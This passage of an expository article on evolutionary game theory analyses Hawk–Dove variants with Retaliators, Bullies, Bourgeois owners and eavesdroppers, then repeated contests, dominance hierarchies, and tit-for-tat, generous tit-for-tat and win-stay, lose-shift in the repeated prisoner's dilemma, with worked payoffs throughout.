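The mixture of Hawks and Doves remains stable after this change, however, because a rare Retaliator in it averages 0.05, still far below 0.5. The population now has two attractors, with an unstable equilibrium between them at about 9% Hawks, 63% Doves and 28% Retaliators. A small edge therefore protects an established population of Retaliators but doesn't help them much where Hawks are already common.

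Retaliators decline if Doves do slightly better than they do in peaceful contests. This might happen if Retaliators have to keep weapons they rarely use. Doves would then spread among Retaliators even with no Hawks present, and Hawks would spread after them. Theory gives no general reason to expect such a small difference to favor one strategy over the other, so researchers would have to measure it in a particular species.

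### Retaliators, or Hawks and Bullies

In a companion paper circulated in 1979, *Dynamics of the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Zeeman applied the same reasoning to four of the original contest's five strategies, leaving out Prober-Retaliator. Retaliator was the best strategy but only a weak attractor, because the game was unstable. When he adjusted the game to make it stable, Retaliator became a proper attractor. To his surprise, a second attractor also appeared, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, which he thought had implications for the evolution of pecking orders.

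Gale and Eaves had already found the Hawk–Bully mixture, and Dawkins took it to be the true ESS in place of Retaliator. But Maynard Smith and Parker described it as an alternative to retaliation, and said that a species' ancestral behaviour determined which of the two evolved. Zeeman's result supports their reading.

The calculation with Bullies shows why the second attractor is easy to miss. With Schuster and colleagues' payoffs, rare Retaliators do exactly as well as Hawks in a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, then gain an advantage once they begin to meet each other. If Hawks do even slightly better than Retaliators against Hawks or Bullies, rare Retaliators fall behind before they can benefit from meeting each other. The 1973 payoffs give Hawks this advantage against both.

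One can verify the mixture from those payoffs, which Wadhawan (2013) reprints. If a share p of the population are Hawks and the rest are Bullies, the averages are

Hawk: −19.5p + 74.6(1 − p)

Bully: 4.9p + 41.5(1 − p).

They are equal when p = 33.1/57.5, or about 57.6%. If Hawks become more common than this, Bullies do better than Hawks, and if Hawks become rarer, they do better than Bullies, so the mixture corrects itself. A few individuals of each strategy would earn:

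| Strategy | Average payoff among 57.6% Hawks and 42.4% Bullies |
|---|---|
| Hawk | 20.4 |
| Bully | 20.4 |
| Mouse | 19.5 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 13.6 |
| Retaliator | 11.4 |

Every other strategy does worse than the residents, so none can invade. The residents' margin is wide over both kinds of retaliator but less than one point over Mouse, which is within the simulation's sampling error. If a Bully had averaged 3.9 against Hawks instead of 4.9, the residents would have averaged slightly less than 19.5 and Mice could have joined them. It seems safe to conclude that Retaliators cannot invade, but less safe to say that the mixture contains only Hawks and Bullies.

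Members of this population earn an average of 20.4, compared with 29.0 in a population of Retaliators. Selection does not move a population from the worse attractor to the better one, because the first Retaliators to appear would earn about half as much as everyone else.

Zeeman also proved that every ESS is an attractor, but that some attractors are not ESSs. In one of his examples, three strategies in equal shares form an attractor even though a mutant can at first do slightly better than the mixture. As the mutants spread, another strategy grows and removes their advantage, and the population spirals back to equal shares. He also showed that if an ESS contains every available strategy, it is the only attractor. Neither the Retaliator population nor the Hawk–Bully mixture contains every strategy, so both can be stable in the same game.

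### Mistakes in carrying out a strategy

So far, every animal has followed its chosen strategy. Kleshnina and colleagues let animals sometimes carry out a different one by mistake, which they call incompetence. Competence runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no mistakes. In their example, V = 2 and C = 4. At zero competence, an animal that chooses Hawk is equally likely to act as a Hawk or a Dove. One that chooses Dove is equally likely to act as any of the three types. One that chooses Retaliator acts as a Dove half the time, a Hawk a quarter of the time and a Retaliator a quarter of the time. The probabilities of these errors all shrink in proportion as competence rises.

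Below a competence of one-third, choosing Hawk is an ESS, but the animals behave less aggressively than they choose to. At zero competence, a population that always chooses Hawk escalates half the time, the same rate as in the stable mixture of the ordinary game.

When competence is between one-third and 1, the only ESS is a mixture of Hawks and Doves. Well-established Retaliators still beat Hawks, but Doves then beat Retaliators, and without Retaliators the Hawks return. This happens even when competence is only slightly below 1.

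The reason is probably free riding again. When a Retaliator attacks by mistake, a Dove runs away and gets 0, while another Retaliator hits back and gets −1. These occasional mistaken attacks therefore favour Doves even when nobody has chosen Hawk.

The result depends on which mistakes the animals make. A Dove that attacks a Retaliator by mistake starts a fight and loses 2 points compared with a peaceful contest. When mistakes are rare, the payoffs imply that Doves keep their advantage over a population of Retaliators only if they attack by mistake less than 1.5 times as often as Retaliators do. In Kleshnina and colleagues' example the ratio is about 1.33, which is fairly close to the limit. Doves would have a larger advantage if both attacked by mistake equally often, while Retaliators would win if Doves did so much more often. Kleshnina and colleagues used a single set of error rates as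 a demonstration, so their example shows that small errors can undo retaliation, but not how often they would.

### Fighting only as the owner

Animals can also avoid fights by responding to something other than each other's behaviour. In most contests over a territory, one animal was there first. An animal playing the strategy usually known as Bourgeois escalates if it is the owner and behaves like a Dove if it is the intruder.

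Suppose that each animal is the owner in half of its contests, that both animals can tell who the owner is, and that ownership affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. Two Bourgeois animals never fight, because the intruder gives way. Each gets the whole prize when it is the owner and nothing when it is the intruder, so it averages V/2. Other strategies earn the following against Bourgeois:

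Hawk: V/2 + (V − C)/4 = (3V − C)/4

Dove: V/4

Retaliator: V/4 + (V − C)/4 = (2V − C)/4.

A Hawk, for example, takes the prize unopposed when it is the owner and has to fight when it is the intruder. Its payoff is below V/2 whenever V is below C. The payoffs to Dove and Retaliator are below V/2 in any case. Bourgeois is therefore a strict ESS against all three when V is below C, which means that every rare alternative does worse against it and no tie arises. In numbers, with V = 2 and C = 4:

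| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a Retaliator | against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Neither Bourgeois nor Retaliator can invade the other. Each earns 1 against its own kind and 0 against the other, because a Retaliator fights back when a Bourgeois owner attacks it. When only these two strategies are present, whichever makes up more than half the population takes over, whatever the values of V and C.

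Unlike Retaliator, Bourgeois prevents Doves from accumulating, because a Dove among Bourgeois animals earns half as much as they do. Bourgeois can also invade the stable mixture of Hawks and Doves, which Retaliator cannot. It earns the same 0.5 as the residents while rare, then does better than they do once Bourgeois animals start to meet each other. If repeated Hawk invasions destroy a population of Retaliators, contests may therefore become peaceful again under the Bourgeois rule, provided the animals can recognise owners.

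Maynard Smith and Parker pointed out that the opposite rule, under which intruders fight and owners give way, is equally stable on these assumptions. They expected ownership to be worth something in practice, for example because an owner has already learned the boundaries or built a nest. For contests won by waiting longer, they showed that if owners have more to gain, a population that at first ignored ownership would evolve towards letting the owner win. They also expected real fights where animals have imperfect information about their roles.

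Group membership could also serve as a cue. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on evolution of cooperation*, studied "Cooperators" that behave as Doves towards members of their own group and as Hawks towards everyone else. If recognising a member doesn't reduce a Cooperator's payoff, a single group of any starting size beats Hawks. If it does, a small group cannot invade an established population of Hawks. With Sobkowicz's figures of 4 for the payoff each side loses in a fight and 1.5 for the payoff lost to recognition, a single group would need to make up more than 37.5% of a population otherwise made up of Hawks. The standard game assumes that Retaliators lose no payoff by detecting an attack, but this matters less because an attack is hard to miss.

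When the value of the prize, V, exceeds C, Hawks can invade a Bourgeois population because an intruding Hawk gains by fighting the owner. With V = 4 and C = 2, a Hawk earns 2.5 among Bourgeois animals, while they earn 2 from one another. Hawks can't invade a population of Retaliators at these values, because a Hawk would have to fight in every contest, not just when it is the intruder, and would earn only 1.

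## Retaliation when the same two players keep meeting

When the same two animals are likely to meet again, a victim can also retaliate at the next meeting. This delayed retaliation can keep the peace too, but one round of it is not enough, and a player free to choose might not carry it out.

Suppose the two players simultaneously choose to escalate or stay peaceful at every meeting, with the Hawk–Dove payoffs. V is below C unless stated otherwise, and δ is again the chance of another meeting after each one. If V = 2 and C = 4, each player loses 1 on average in a fight and gains 1 by sharing. Two players that always share expect a total of V/(2(1 − δ)) each, which is 10 if δ = 0.9.

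### How long retaliation has to last

Against tit-for-tat, an opponent that always escalates takes V at the first meeting and has to fight at every later one, so its total is

V + δ(V − C)/(2(1 − δ)).

This is no more than it would get by sharing if

δ ≥ V/(V + C),

which is 1/3 in the example. At δ = 0.9 the constant attacker ends up with −7.

A cleverer opponent attacks, retreats while tit-for-tat retaliates, and attacks again once tit-for-tat is peaceful. The opponent gets V at every other meeting, for a total of V/(1 − δ²), which exceeds the total from sharing by V/(2(1 + δ)) for any δ below 1. At δ = 0.9 it gets 10.5, while tit-for-tat gets 9.5. Retaliating returns to the victim exactly what it lost, but one meeting later, and that meeting may never happen. The two never fight, so C does not appear in the formula and deadlier weapons would not deter the opponent.

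The damage is limited, though, because two of these alternators attack each other at the same meetings and do badly together. With δ = 0.9, they would stop spreading once they made up 5% of a population that otherwise played tit-for-tat.

Longer memory would not let a player guarantee itself an equal share. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, studied which relationships between the two payoffs one player can enforce whatever the other does. They proved that if a player can enforce a symmetric relationship, such as equal payoffs, in a single round, it can do so in games of every length. Otherwise, it can do so only in a game that never ends. Nobody can guarantee equal payoffs in a single round of Hawk–Dove, so no strategy can guarantee them in the repeated game while δ is below 1.

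A player can still make attacks unprofitable by retaliating for longer. Suppose that it escalates at the next two meetings after an attack. The attacker does best to yield at both, so over the three meetings it gets V, when it could have had V/2 + δV/2 + δ²V/2 by sharing. The attack does not pay if

δ + δ² ≥ 1,

or δ of at least 0.618. A third round of retaliation lowers the threshold to 0.544. Under permanent retaliation the attacker gets V once and nothing afterwards, so attacking does not pay if V ≤ V/(2(1 − δ)), which means δ of at least 1/2.

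| Response to an attack | Opponent | Attacking does not pay if | With V = 2, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always escalates | δ ≥ V/(V + C) | δ ≥ 0.333 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternates attack and retreat | Never, for δ below 1 | Never |
| Two rounds of retaliation | Attacks, then yields | δ + δ² ≥ 1 | δ ≥ 0.618 |
| Permanent retaliation | Attacks, then yields | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 0.5 |

No threat is stronger than permanent retaliation, because a player can always avoid losses by yielding. If the chance of meeting again, δ, is below one half, the threat of later retaliation cannot keep two players sharing at every meeting. This limit does not apply to retaliation within a single contest. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, tit-for-tat usually also deters players from taking turns exploiting each other if δ is high enough, because a pair earns less that way than by cooperating.

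Permanent retaliators still tie with Doves when meetings are repeated, so Doves can accumulate among them by chance. At δ = 0.9, a Hawk earns 20 from a Dove and −7 from a permanent retaliator, so it does better than the residents once Doves exceed 63% of the population. A Bully earns 20 from a Dove and 1.1 from a permanent retaliator, so it can invade once Doves exceed 47%. These thresholds are close to the two-thirds and one-half that applied when animals met only once.

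### Fighting a committed hawk

These thresholds all assume that the victim actually retaliates. As in a single contest, a player that weighs each move does better to yield if the attacker keeps escalating, and repeated meetings increase the loss from fighting. At δ = 0.9, fighting such an opponent from now on has an expected payoff of −10, while yielding has a payoff of 0. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma.

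The threat becomes credible if both players expect the attacker to give way. Suppose that after an unprovoked attack the victim escalates and the attacker yields, either for two meetings or forever. The victim prefers to retaliate because it gets 2 instead of the 1 it would earn by staying peaceful. The attacker is willing to yield because resisting would earn it −1. This pattern is subgame perfect, meaning that neither player has a reason to depart from it at any stage. The thresholds of 0.618 and 1/2 still apply.

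But the payoffs do not determine who gives way. If both players expect the attacker to keep attacking and the victim to yield, that pattern is just as self-consistent. Whether retaliation works therefore depends on what each believes about the other, and a player can gain by making its own intentions impossible to change.

The next table shows total payoffs for δ = 0.9. A committed hawk always escalates, and its opponent knows this. The adaptable player knows its opponent's strategy in advance and chooses the best reply.

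| Total payoff to | against a committed hawk | against a permanent retaliator | against an adaptable player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed hawk | −10 | −7 | 20 |
| Permanent retaliator | −9 | 10 | 10 |
| Adaptable player | 0 | 10 | Depends on what they expect |

The retaliator does better than the hawk in the first two columns. A committed hawk does well only against an opponent that gives way, where its payoff is twice that of any other strategy. A player that could commit first would therefore choose to be a hawk and get 20. If the opponent had already committed to permanent retaliation, the best reply would be to share. Committing to retaliation is therefore valuable if it comes before the attacker's commitment, but committing afterwards lowers the player's payoff from 0 to −9.

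Adaptable players do better than permanent Retaliators against Hawks and equally well against Retaliators. They create the same free-rider problem that Doves create in a population of Retaliators.

Commitments are often hard to verify, although programs that can read each other's source code might manage it. Suppose that a victim thinks there is a probability q that its attacker is a committed hawk, and otherwise expects it to yield for good as soon as anyone resists. The victim can fight once and give in if the attacker turns out to be committed. This is worth doing if

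(1 − q)V/(1 − δ) > q(C − V)/2.

In the example, a victim who will never meet the attacker again should resist if q is below 67%. At δ = 0.9, the threshold rises to 95%, because the winner can expect ten meetings' worth of prizes, including the present one. Long relationships therefore make a victim much more willing to resist. But the attacker can reason in the same way about whether the victim is bluffing, so the prospect of many future meetings can also cause fights at the beginning.

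### Dominance and taking turns

If one player always escalates and the other always yields, neither can gain by changing. The first would get 1 instead of 2 by being peaceful, and the second would get −1 instead of 0 by resisting. Animal behaviour researchers call this lasting arrangement a dominance relationship. It doesn't depend on threats about future encounters, so it is an equilibrium at any δ.

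Taking turns also works at any δ. At each meeting, one player takes the prize and the other yields, and they swap roles next time. A player gains nothing by attacking out of turn, since that would only start a fight.

| Arrangement at δ = 0.9 | Total payoffs | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing at every meeting | 10 and 10 | A credible threat, and δ of at least 1/2 |
| Dominance | 20 and 0 | Agreement on who is dominant |
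| Taking turns | 10.5 and 9.5 | Agreement on whose turn it is |

None of the three involves fighting, and each yields a total of 20. An animal equally likely to be dominant or subordinate expects 10, the same as it would get by sharing. Conditional cooperation therefore offers no higher average payoff in this game than a fixed hierarchy. It gives each individual an equal share, but of the three, only sharing at every meeting needs retaliation to support it.

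If one of two tit-for-tat players attacks by mistake, the other copies the attack at the next meeting, the first copies that at the following one, and they keep taking turns. In many prisoner's dilemmas this alternation lowers both players' average payoffs. In the Hawk-Dove game each player still averages V/2 per meeting, so the pair loses nothing until a second mistake leads both to escalate at once.

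Sharing and taking turns are exactly equal under the standard payoffs, but not in general. Taking turns is better if peaceful rivals lose time in displays. Sharing is better if half a prize is worth more than half as much as a whole one, as it might be to a hungry animal. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated what evolves in both cases, in the Hawk–Dove game (which he calls Snowdrift) and several others. His players occasionally made errors in carrying out their strategies, copied others that had earned more, and sometimes switched to a random strategy.

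In populations of 1,000 with a 1% chance of switching strategy at random, strategies that remembered the last two meetings reached the highest available payoff in almost every game. They evolved either to share or to swap roles at every meeting, depending on which gave the higher payoff. Smaller populations with rarer random changes often remained at low payoffs, so the result depends on new strategies appearing regularly. The main simulations also assume a game that never ends, so an alternator's early lead over tit-for-tat has no effect.

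Players that remembered only the last meeting sometimes did much worse, because they fell into what Nowak calls the "Hold-trap". They tended to evolve strategies that kept one player dominant for a long time instead of taking turns. The efficient form of such a strategy was unstable, since a variant that pushed harder for the dominant role could replace it. In games like Hawk–Dove, the winning variant attacked unless it had just yielded to an attack. When two of these players both attack, they keep fighting until one yields by mistake. Once this variant had taken over, a few turn-takers could not invade. The simulations suggest that the trap exists only where yielding to an attacker is better than sharing peacefully. The standard Hawk–Dove payoffs do not meet this condition, but they would if displaying reduced each player's payoff by more than half the value of the prize.

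Remembering only one meeting also makes it harder to retaliate credibly. A player that yielded to an attacker last time can't tell whether it was the victim of a new attack or was being punished for its own earlier attack, because it remembers the same thing in both cases. A rule under which the attacker yields for two meetings requires players to tell these cases apart.

### What the folk theorem settles

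By the folk theorem for repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets more than the minimum its opponent could hold it to. Nowak gives this minimum as the payoff for mutual defection, which is correct for the prisoner's dilemma. In Hawk–Dove with V below C, the minimum is higher than the payoff for mutual fighting, because a player can always yield and get 0 instead of −1. Both players escalating forever is therefore not an equilibrium here, although both defecting forever is one in the prisoner's dilemma.

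The theorem shows that peace between self-interested players is possible when δ is high enough, but it also allows many other outcomes. One player could get 1.9 and the other 0.1, or the pair could fight at 45% of meetings and share at the rest, leaving each with an average of 0.1. Either player would accept this arrangement if it expected worse treatment after departing from it.

It does not show which of these equilibria a population would reach, or whether a strategy could spread from a few individuals. It also leaves out drift, which can weaken a population of retaliators even though no member gains by attacking. Answering these questions requires specifying which strategies compete and what the animals know.

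### When one animal is stronger

Real rivals are seldom equally strong. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019) allowed one animal to have a better chance of winning each fight and let some strategies take this into account. They set the prize at 1. Each fight took 0.1 from the winner's payoff and 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2 from the loser's, depending on the tournament. For evenly matched animals, the sum of the two deductions is equivalent to C, so C was 0.3, 0.7 or 1.3 times V.

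Each pair of strategies played 10,000 contests, with up to 1,000 meetings in each and δ = 0.995. The stronger animal's advantage ranged from none to certain victory. Sixteen strategies competed when animals knew their chances of winning in advance. Seven of them used this information and nine ignored it.

Only one was an evolutionarily stable strategy at all three costs. It plays tit-for-tat when both animals would gain on average from a fight, unless the opponent is so much weaker that fighting pays better than sharing, in which case it always attacks. When a fight would cost the weaker animal more than it gained, the stronger always escalates and the weaker always yields. The outcome for two animals with this strategy depends on how unequal they are:

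| Combined cost of a fight | Stronger animal's chance of winning a fight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Below 64% | Sharing |
| 0.3 | 64% to 82% | Fighting at every meeting after the first |
| 0.3 | Above 82% | Dominance |
| 0.7 | Below 60% | Sharing |
| 0.7 | Above 60% | Dominance |
| 1.3 | Any advantage | Dominance |

The middle range at the lowest cost is the most violent. The weaker animal retaliates because even a fight it will probably lose is worth more to it than yielding. But the stronger one gains more by fighting than by sharing, so retaliation does not stop it.

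Hall and colleagues conclude that animals share only when fighting does little harm and they are similar in strength. Sharing occurred in two tournaments, and in both the value of the resource (V) exceeded the harm from fighting (C). In those conditions the weaker animal would rather fight than yield, so its threat is credible even if it doesn't expect the attacker to back down. When V was below C, even a tiny difference in strength led to dominance.

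Some payoffs from the tournament with the most harmful fights show how retaliators fared. "Dominance by strength" means always escalating against a weaker animal and yielding to a stronger one. When fights are this harmful, the stable strategy reduces to dominance by strength. "Selective attack" means escalating against an opponent so weak that fighting yields more than sharing, never escalating when fighting would bring a loss on average, and playing tit-for-tat otherwise.

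| Average total payoff to | against always escalating | against never escalating | against permanent retaliation | against dominance by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always escalating | −29.7 | 198.7 | −28.7 | 33.0 |
| Never escalating | 0.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 49.7 |
| Permanent retaliation | −29.6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | −16.2 |
| Dominance by strength | 36.5 | 149.0 | 86.4 | 99.3 |
| Selective attack | 37.4 | 116.8 | 106.4 | 67.2 |

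When permanent retaliators are common, animals that follow dominance by strength cannot invade, because they earn 86.4 while the retaliators earn 99.3. When retaliators are rare among animals that follow dominance, they do terribly, because they are the weaker animal half the time and fight anyway. Each strategy can therefore resist the other once it is common, as Retaliator and Bourgeois can when ownership settles contests.

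However, selective attack can invade the permanent retaliators. Its users attack only when they would win at least 81% of fights, and at those odds they gain more from attacking than they lose to retaliation. Once selective attack is common, animals following dominance by strength earn 131.5 against it, compared with the 99.3 its users earn against each other. The payoffs suggest that a population could move from retaliation to selective attack and then to dominance by strength, though the tournament did not track a population through these changes.

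This evidence against sharing is not conclusive when V is below C. Hall and colleagues considered a limited list of strategies, and none of those based on the last meeting could make an attacker yield for two rounds before returning to peace. The informed animals in their model also knew their exact chance of winning, and a selective attacker needs this information to choose its victims.

### Fighting to find out

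In a second set of tournaments, the animals did not know who was stronger and had to learn by fighting. They used Bayes' rule to update their estimates after every win or loss. Hall and colleagues tried sixteen ways of turning these estimates into behaviour, which differed mainly in how much evidence an animal needed before it became less aggressive. Under many of the strategies that were hardest to invade, animals escalated at every meeting at first and settled into a stable relationship later. Closely matched animals took longer to settle.

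Permanent retaliation did very well against these learners. An animal that attacks to test its strength provokes a retaliator into fighting at every later meeting, and the harm from those fights usually outweighs the value of the information. Every learning strategy did worse against permanent retaliators than the retaliators did against each other. Only peaceful strategies such as Dove and tit-for-tat could enter a population of retaliators, and they did so by drift. Uncertainty about strength therefore protects retaliators from the selective attackers that could exploit them when strength was known.

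*Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2013), an earlier model by three of the same researchers, explains why animals might accept damaging fights at first. An animal that wrongly accepts a subordinate position may lose this prize and every later one. A few early fights can be worthwhile if they prevent this mistake. After that, the weaker animal yields without even a display. More frequent meetings can speed up this learning, so aggression may fall as a group's members interact more. This depends on their relative strength staying fairly constant; otherwise they would need to test each other again.

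A hierarchy can form even if all the animals start out equal. In Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016), *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, every win raised an animal's fighting ability and every loss in a fight reduced it. Before each contest, an animal compared its ability with its opponent's and fought only if the ratio was above its own chosen threshold. For any given conditions, the model had a single best threshold. When the animals used it, a hierarchy formed quickly, and after that no two animals both chose to fight. An early win due entirely to luck could therefore create a lasting difference in rank.

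Memory of earlier meetings can take the place of visible differences in strength. Crowley (2001), in *Dangerous games and the emergence of social structure*, evolved strategies on a computer for contests in which the loser usually lost more than the winner gained. Each player could be "careful" or "daring", and the average gain was highest when one was careful and the other daring. Two of the memory-based strategies that evolved were particularly good at reaching and keeping this arrangement. Stable dominance was more common when both players knew each other's size, when they could remember earlier meetings, and when fighting was especially dangerous. The effect of danger agrees with the tournaments of Hall and colleagues, in which heavier losses from fighting also favoured dominance.

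Together with Nowak's simulations, these models suggest that the prospect of severe injury discourages fighting but does not necessarily give retaliators an advantage. When a fight would badly hurt both sides, any cue about who should yield can be enough to prevent it.

### When others are watching

An animal can also learn about an opponent by watching it fight others. Johnstone extended the Hawk–Dove game to include these eavesdroppers. Suppose an eavesdropper plays Dove against an opponent that won its last contest and Hawk against one that lost. With V = 2 and C = 4, a rare eavesdropper among equal numbers of Hawks and Doves averages 0.75, while Hawks and Doves average 0.5, so eavesdroppers spread.

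The three types then do equally well when the population is 50% Hawks, 10% Doves and 40% eavesdroppers. Animals choose to escalate 70% of the time, up from 50% before the eavesdroppers arrived. Both animals escalate in about 44% of contests, up from 25%, and the average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The 44% is lower than the 49% expected if the two animals' choices were unrelated, because eavesdroppers avoid many of the opponents most likely to fight.

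Aggression increases because a win may also lead the next eavesdropper to give way without a fight. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, which extended Johnstone's approach to contests between relatives, found the same incentive. When contestants were only distantly related, fights were again less frequent than the general level of aggression would suggest. At intermediate relatedness, this effect disappeared because aggressive animals met each other more often than they would by chance. Among close relatives, the whole population became Doves, so there were no fights.

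Eavesdroppers of this kind respond to whether an animal won its last contest, not whether it retaliates. A Retaliator that has just lost a peaceful contest therefore invites attack, even if it would fight back. Reputation could protect Retaliators only if observers noticed how an animal responds when provoked, and they can't see that unless another animal attacks it.

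## Conditional cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, retaliating against a persistent defector immediately yields a higher payoff than continuing to cooperate. Theorists have used the game to study which cooperative strategies can resist invasion and how they could begin to spread. The examples below use the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with δ = 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

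### When tit-for-tat resists invasion

In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton worked out when a population playing tit-for-tat can keep out every rare alternative. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives their condition as

δ ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit-for-tat responds only to the opponent's last move, so the opponent faces either a tit-for-tat player about to cooperate or one about to defect. The best move in each situation is the same every time it recurs. The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore to cooperate always, to defect always, or to alternate between defecting and cooperating. With these payoffs, constant defection does no better than constant cooperation if the probability of another round is at least 1/2, and alternation does no better if it is at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat therefore resists invasion if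 pairs play at least three rounds on average.

The table gives the total payoffs at δ = 0.9.

| Total payoff to | against tit-for-tat | against a constant defector | against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 0 | 30 |

An alternator gets 26.3 from tit-for-tat, which is also less than 30.

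Constant defectors resist invasion too. A single tit-for-tat player among them gets 9, one point less than they do, because it loses the first round of every pairing. But tit-for-tat players do so well with each other that they don't need to be common. If their share of the population is x, they do better than the defectors when

30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x),

or x > 1/17, about 6%. The threshold is higher when pairs meet fewer times. At δ = 2/3 it is one third.

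An even smaller group can spread if its members tend to meet each other. Even when tit-for-tat players are a negligible part of the population, they do better than defectors if more than one in 21 of their pairings is with another tit-for-tat player. Clustering does not help defectors in the same way, because they do badly with each other. Axelrod and Hamilton therefore thought that evolution would move towards reciprocity more easily than away from it.

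All of this requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round because nobody can retaliate afterward. Retaliation then can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Why no strategy is an ESS

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that a pure strategy, which leaves nothing to chance, cannot be evolutionarily stable in this game. Their result does not contradict Axelrod and Hamilton's condition, which guarantees only neutral stability. An alternative that ties with tit-for-tat can gain an advantage over it when a third strategy is present.

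Brembs illustrates this with tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. It behaves like tit-for-tat when the two meet, since neither defects first. Suppose mutation keeps producing a few "suspicious" players, which defect in the first round and copy their opponent afterwards. Tit-for-tat gets into an endless exchange of defections with a suspicious player and earns 23.7. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection and cooperates with the suspicious player from then on, so it earns 27 and spreads. But a suspicious player earns 32 against tit-for-two-tats, more than the 30 that tit-for-two-tats players earn from each other, so suspicious players can exploit them.

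Nearly every strategy has a twin of this kind, which plays identically against it but would respond differently to something neither of them does. Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof covers every pure strategy when δ exceeds the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 here. Lorberbaum later extended the proof to strategies that randomise.

The result also applies to constant defection. Suspicious players always defect against constant defectors, so their numbers can grow by drift in a population of them. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, point out that this allows invasion by a third strategy, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent's previous move. Its second cooperative move establishes lasting cooperation with the suspicious players. At δ = 0.9, this strategy can spread once suspicious players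 make up about 10% of the population.

### Unconditional cooperators as free riders

Unconditional cooperation is the simplest strategy that behaves the same as tit-for-tat when no one defects. If its share among tit-for-tat players drifts up to c, a rare defector scores an average of 14(1 − c) + 50c, which exceeds the residents' 30 when c is above 4/9, or about 44%.

This is the same weakness that Doves create among Retaliators, but what happens next is different. A defector leaves an unconditional cooperator with 0 and a tit-for-tat player with 9, so its arrival reduces the share of the free riders. The replicator equation shows how far. Let a be the ratio of unconditional cooperators to tit-for-tat players, and b the ratio of defectors to tit-for-tat players. The population then follows the path

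b = 16 − 2a + K/a^(1/9),

where K depends on the starting shares. If a population is half tit-for-tat and half unconditional cooperators, a few defectors multiply at first but never reach 3% of the population. They die out after reducing the unconditional cooperators to about 38%. Defectors take over only if unconditional cooperators outnumber tit-for-tat players by more than eight to one when they arrive, which means a share of about 89%.

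Drift therefore has to remove most retaliators before it destroys cooperation, and defectors that appear regularly would keep reversing it. Cooperation is most at risk when defectors are absent long enough for nearly all retaliators to disappear.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players occasionally defect when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse. One mistake turns mutual cooperation into a feud in which they take turns defecting. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to make both defect at once. If both are defecting, another mistake starts them taking turns again. Over a very long game they spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter both defecting. Each averages

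3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25

instead of 3, as much as two players who toss a coin before every move. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average, because the feuds then last longer too. The loss does take time to appear, however. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time and δ = 0.9, about five pairs in six finish without a single mistake.

Generous tit-for-tat reduces the loss by sometimes cooperating after a defection. According to Brembs, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that the best probability of forgiving is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which is one third here. At that rate, an opponent that defects once gains 2 points, then has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 when the victim retaliates, so it breaks even on average. If the player forgave more often, an opponent would gain by defecting. A feud between two generous players involves three one-sided defections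 on average, counting the mistake that started it. If players make mistakes 1% of the time, each averages about 2.97 points per round in a long game.

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if it received T or R and changes it if it received P or S. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round while the first keeps defecting. Both then receive P, so both return to cooperating. The pair loses 5 points in total, compared with an average of 3 for a pair playing generous tit-for-tat.

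The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift is that unconditional cooperators cannot spread by random drift in a population that plays it. After defecting against an unconditional cooperator by mistake, a win-stay, lose-shift player keeps defecting because the cooperator does not retaliate. In a long game with rare mistakes, the player defects in about half the rounds, so the unconditional cooperator averages 1.5 per round, while win-stay, lose-shift players earn almost 3 from each other.

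Win-stay, lose-shift has more trouble with constant defectors. It cooperates with a defector every other round, which gives the defector an average of (T + P)/2 per round. At these payoffs that is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. Brembs notes that cooperating after mutual defection 99.5% of the time, instead of always, is enough to keep defectors out.

Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) simulated strategies that could have any probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes. They ran 40 simulations with about 100,000 possible mutants. Brembs reports that a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift eventually prevailed in more than 80% of the simulations.

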